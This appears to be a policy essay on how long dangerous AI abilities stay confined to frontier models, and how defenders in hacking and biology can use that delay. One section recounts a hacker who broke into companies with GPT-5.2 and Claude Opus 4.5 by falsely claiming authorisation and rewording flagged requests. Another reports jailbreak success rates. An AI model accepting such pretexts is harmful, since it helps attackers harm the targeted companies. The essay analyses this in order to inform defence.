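Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people, when governments and companies can prepare. They want leading developers to test for such abilities and tell governments what they find, because otherwise nobody else would know that the period had started.

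Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that people can use only the AI models they train themselves, so the critical period would last for years. They cite a reported cost of up to $100 million for training GPT-4. If costs halved every six and a half months, someone with $10,000 would have to wait about seven years to train an equivalent. But that person has to wait only until a well-funded company matches the model and publishes the weights. Pilz and colleagues discuss this exception and describe publication as immediate and irreversible. Theft of a frontier model's weights could end the period even sooner.

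The performance effect also suggests a defence, because whoever has the best model can use it against attackers with worse ones. This should work well for finding software flaws. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it works everywhere, and they worry most about biology. A very good protein-prediction model might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

If an older model can already break into a badly protected company every time, a newer one doesn't help the attacker. A better model helps the company only if the company uses it for defense.

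### The delay as an adaptation buffer

AI policy researcher Helen Toner turned this reasoning into a strategy in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was answering a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and adding technical safeguards. She accepts that misuse could be catastrophic but thinks indefinite restriction would fail.

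A rule aimed at the frontier, such as a limit on who can build the largest computing clusters, applies to a handful of companies at any time. If a rule instead targets a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, it has to cover more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

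The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Model weights have no such bottleneck, because they are a file that anyone can copy.

Toner therefore proposes treating the delay before an ability spreads as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can get ready. Its length is:

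buffer = date of wide availability − date when people can clearly foresee the ability

Unlike a capability lag, the buffer can begin before any frontier model has the ability. Toner thought it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. Under the formula, developers can also lengthen the buffer by delaying publication, which Toner supports, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting.

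In hacking, forecasts have been less useful to defenders than the lag before small and open models catch up with frontier models. Mythos Preview performed well above AISI's earlier trend, and AISI expected Zero Energy to resist AI models for much longer than it did. In both cases, defenders had little warning beyond that lag.

Toner acknowledges that the strategy might not be enough. AI could advance so quickly that several threats arrive at once, or operators of critical infrastructure could be very slow to change. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. Something close to this has since happened to Kimi K3, which became much better at building exploits after about three months of further training, although that took a large company's resources.

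Toner argues that relying on defenders to have the better model works in some cases and belongs in the strategy, but that they still need a buffer because somebody has to put the defences in place. A frontier model that can find a flaw in a water company's control system doesn't help until the company runs the model and installs the fix.

### Who can use the delay

AISI takes much the same view as Toner. It describes the lag as a short "preparation time" for defenders with access to the most capable closed systems. Access is important to that preparation. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations Anthropic chose to receive Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

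It is hard to say how much safer this made anyone. The figure covers flaws found, not flaws fixed, and it comes from the company that ran the programme. Nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have discovered. Still, the programme clearly made some use of the time, since it found thousands of flaws in a few months.

Organisations outside such a programme get less from the delay. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 companies. OpenAI was more open, loosening the safeguards for customers who prove they are legitimate defenders. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the restrictions on Mythos are excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that open models give ordinary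 defenders the same kind of tools attackers can get. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in the argument, but the basic point is sound. A small hospital that can't get into a trusted-access programme gets the new tools no earlier than attackers do.

That is a stronger argument for giving more defenders access sooner than for publishing the weights on the first day, which would give attackers the same tools before anyone had prepared.

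#### Is restriction already pointless?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2026) argues that the debate about restricting Mythos is out of date. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing computer systems instead.

Uren's main example is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS obtained his files and found that he often gave only vague, unskilled instructions and let the model work out the rest. He told the models that the companies had authorised his work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got the job done by rewording the request. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a home computer,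 although he cites no test of this.

The case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can fail badly, even while they are supposed to cover everyone. Newer filters may be better. When Fasano and colleagues tried simple ways around the safeguards, they succeeded 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on protected Claude models. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and a patient attacker would try more than simple tricks.

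Uren's conclusion goes further than the evidence, though. In June he acknowledged that open models could not yet run a completely automated campaign, so there was still a capability to delay. Delaying it can be worthwhile if people use the time well, even if the restriction is certain to fail eventually.

#### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and supports open models, has publicly revised his position. In April 2026, his *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* called it a "blessing" that open models took 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities. Lambert also expected that few people could run an open equivalent of Mythos, which he roughly guessed would need about 100 graphics cards at $10,000 a day.

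Both expectations now look too optimistic. Open models took from under four months to about seven to match various parts of Mythos Preview's ability, so most of the delay Lambert welcomed did not happen. A server that can run Kimi K3 costs about $1,300 a day. Lambert had assumed a model almost three times as large, which explains some of the difference between this price and his estimate.

In the autumn, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. A few weeks later, a run of critical flaws that people in the industry called "Black October" emerged in widely used software, including GitLab, a service for storing and managing code.

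In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it. He says "fine" was the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how companies handle software. He also points out that finding an exploit is only one step, since an attacker with GLM-5.3's Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

This seems a fair reading, but the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release was not strong evidence. A careful intruder may spend months inside a network before anyone notices, and victims often don't know which model the attacker used. The flaws disclosed in Black October are equally hard to interpret, because defenders also find flaws with AI tools. The surge in disclosures may partly reflect the preparation that the delay was meant to allow.

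The same caution applies to an argument Epoch AI reports from sceptics, who note that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on many hacking tests and caused no catastrophe when it launched. GPT-5.5 was a closed model with safeguards, so its uneventful launch may mean the danger was exaggerated or that the safeguards worked.

#### People who never leave hosted services

A more hopeful argument is that safeguards stay useful after an ability has spread because most people keep using hosted services. These are easier to use than downloading a huge model and renting a server, and the closed models are better. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that closed models held the top eight places on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in October.

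How much misuse this prevents depends on three shares:

share of misuse prevented = h × s × (1 − w)

Here *h* is the share of would-be misusers who start with a protected service, *s* is the share of those whom the safeguards stop, and *w* is the share of the stopped who switch to an open model and succeed there. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% start with a protected service and the safeguards stop 80% of them. The safeguards then prevent 72% of misuse if nobody switches, but only 36% if half of those stopped switch and succeed.

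There seem to be no published figures for any of the three. The hacker in Uren's example used closed models, which fits a high *h*, but the safeguards hardly slowed him, so *s* was close to zero in his case. The people who switch are also likely to be the most determined, so safeguards that prevent most cases of misuse could prevent a much smaller share of the serious harm. That matters more in biology, where one success could kill a great many people, than in hacking, where much of the damage comes from many ordinary crimes.

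### What defenders can do with the same delay

A five-month delay is long enough to fix a known flaw in a browser many times over. It is nowhere near long enough to set up a national system for screening orders of synthetic DNA. If defenders start work as soon as a frontier model gains an ability, then:

time exposed = time the defence takes − lag

If the result is negative, the defence is ready before the ability spreads. The table assumes a lag of five months, and its times are assumptions that illustrate the arithmetic. Two weeks is realistic for a browser, since KIberblick lists three major versions of Firefox for the 40 days from September 17 to October 26, 2026.

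| Defence | Time it takes | Share finished when the ability spreads | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing one known browser flaw | 2 weeks | All of it | None |
| Replacing a utility's outdated equipment | 18 months | 28% | 13 months |
| Requiring companies to screen DNA orders | 3 years | 14% | 31 months |
| Building spare vaccine factories | 5 years | 8% | 55 months |

The history of DNA screening suggests that three years is optimistic. Companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence against those of known dangerous organisms. DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall reviewed the options for screening in 2017, in a paper cited by Pilz and colleagues, but the White House did not order new screening rules until 2023. Toner later listed wider screening among the things still to be done.

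Scientists can't design a vaccine for a new virus until they know what the virus is, so most of that work can't begin during the delay. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was extraordinarily fast, and they built on years of earlier research. A delay does allow general preparation. Toner suggests drugs that work against many viruses, factories that can increase production quickly, stockpiles of protective equipment and better systems for spotting outbreaks.

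Software defence is also slower than the browser row implies. A fix helps only once people install it, and some old devices never receive one. Developers who publish a fix early can tell attackers where to look, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. There may also be too many flaws to handle at once. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that specialists who respond to hacks were strained after Black October. Companies also keep writing new code, so each more capable model finds more flaws to fix.

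In five months, well-organised defenders can finish a good part of the urgent work against hacking, but they can only start on the urgent work in biology.

Delays are still valuable in biology. An extra month of lag makes no difference to the browser flaw, which developers have already fixed, but it shortens the exposure in each of the other rows by a month. If an extra month without a defence against engineered viruses carries even a small risk of a pandemic, avoiding that month could be worth more than any delay in hacking. But a short lag in biology can't remove the need to start work on defences beforehand.

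The harm from reacting late also differs between hacking and biology. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that criminals with open models would do limited damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, and that hundreds of people already get hacked every day. On this view, society can wait to see how bad the hacking gets before restricting anything. The argument is reasonable for ordinary crime but weaker for attacks on hospitals or power grids. It doesn't apply to a contagious virus, which keeps spreading while governments decide how to respond.

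### Measures that outlast the lag

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the alternative to controlling models as reducing the harm expected from a given level of spread. Controlling who develops and uses AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Measures that reduce harm in this way don't depend on which model an attacker has.

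Most of these measures are familiar defences against hacking. Organisations can install updates quickly, separate important machines from the rest of the network, watch for intruders and keep backups out of intruders' reach. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already recommends basic protections like these, along with defensive AI tools. Toner also recommends that governments plan how to recover from a major attack, since some attacks will succeed despite any precautions.

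Defenders can use the open models too. Once an open model can find a class of flaws, any company can run it on its private code without asking for access or sending the code to anyone else. An attacker needs only one flaw that the company missed, but usually can't see the company's source code.

The police can also go after criminals and their equipment. Uren describes Operation Endgame, in which several countries' police forces took down 106 servers and domains behind SocGholish, a network that tricked people into installing fake software updates. Dutch police also cleaned 14,971 infected websites. Such successes are often temporary. One criminal service that police disrupted in May 2024 was back by October, and two others returned within three and six months. But criminals lost time rebuilding, and some became more suspicious of one another. Criminals who use AI can also still make careless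 mistakes. The hacker in Uren's example edited his CV on the same hijacked server he used for his attacks, which is how OALABS learned his full name.

In biology, the most useful measures are physical. Pilz and colleagues recommend screening DNA orders and controlling laboratory equipment, because someone with all the necessary knowledge still needs materials. These controls work equally well whether the knowledge came from a frontier model, a small one or a textbook. But a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't check, so screening needs nearly all suppliers to take part. Disease surveillance and protective equipment don't depend on suppliers' checks, and they also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth paying for even if AI never helps anyone make a weapon.

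Controls on hosting companies can still hinder people who depend on rented hardware, and filtering training data can keep rare biological facts out of future models, but neither affects copies already downloaded.

Safeguards that exist only on frontier models can also provide early warning. Developers can see what people try to do with their newest models, and can warn software makers or DNA suppliers about methods that will reach open models a few months later. Defenders have the most time to prepare if developers warn them as soon as they see a problem. If open models lag by four months and a developer waits three months to share what it has found, defenders have only one month left.
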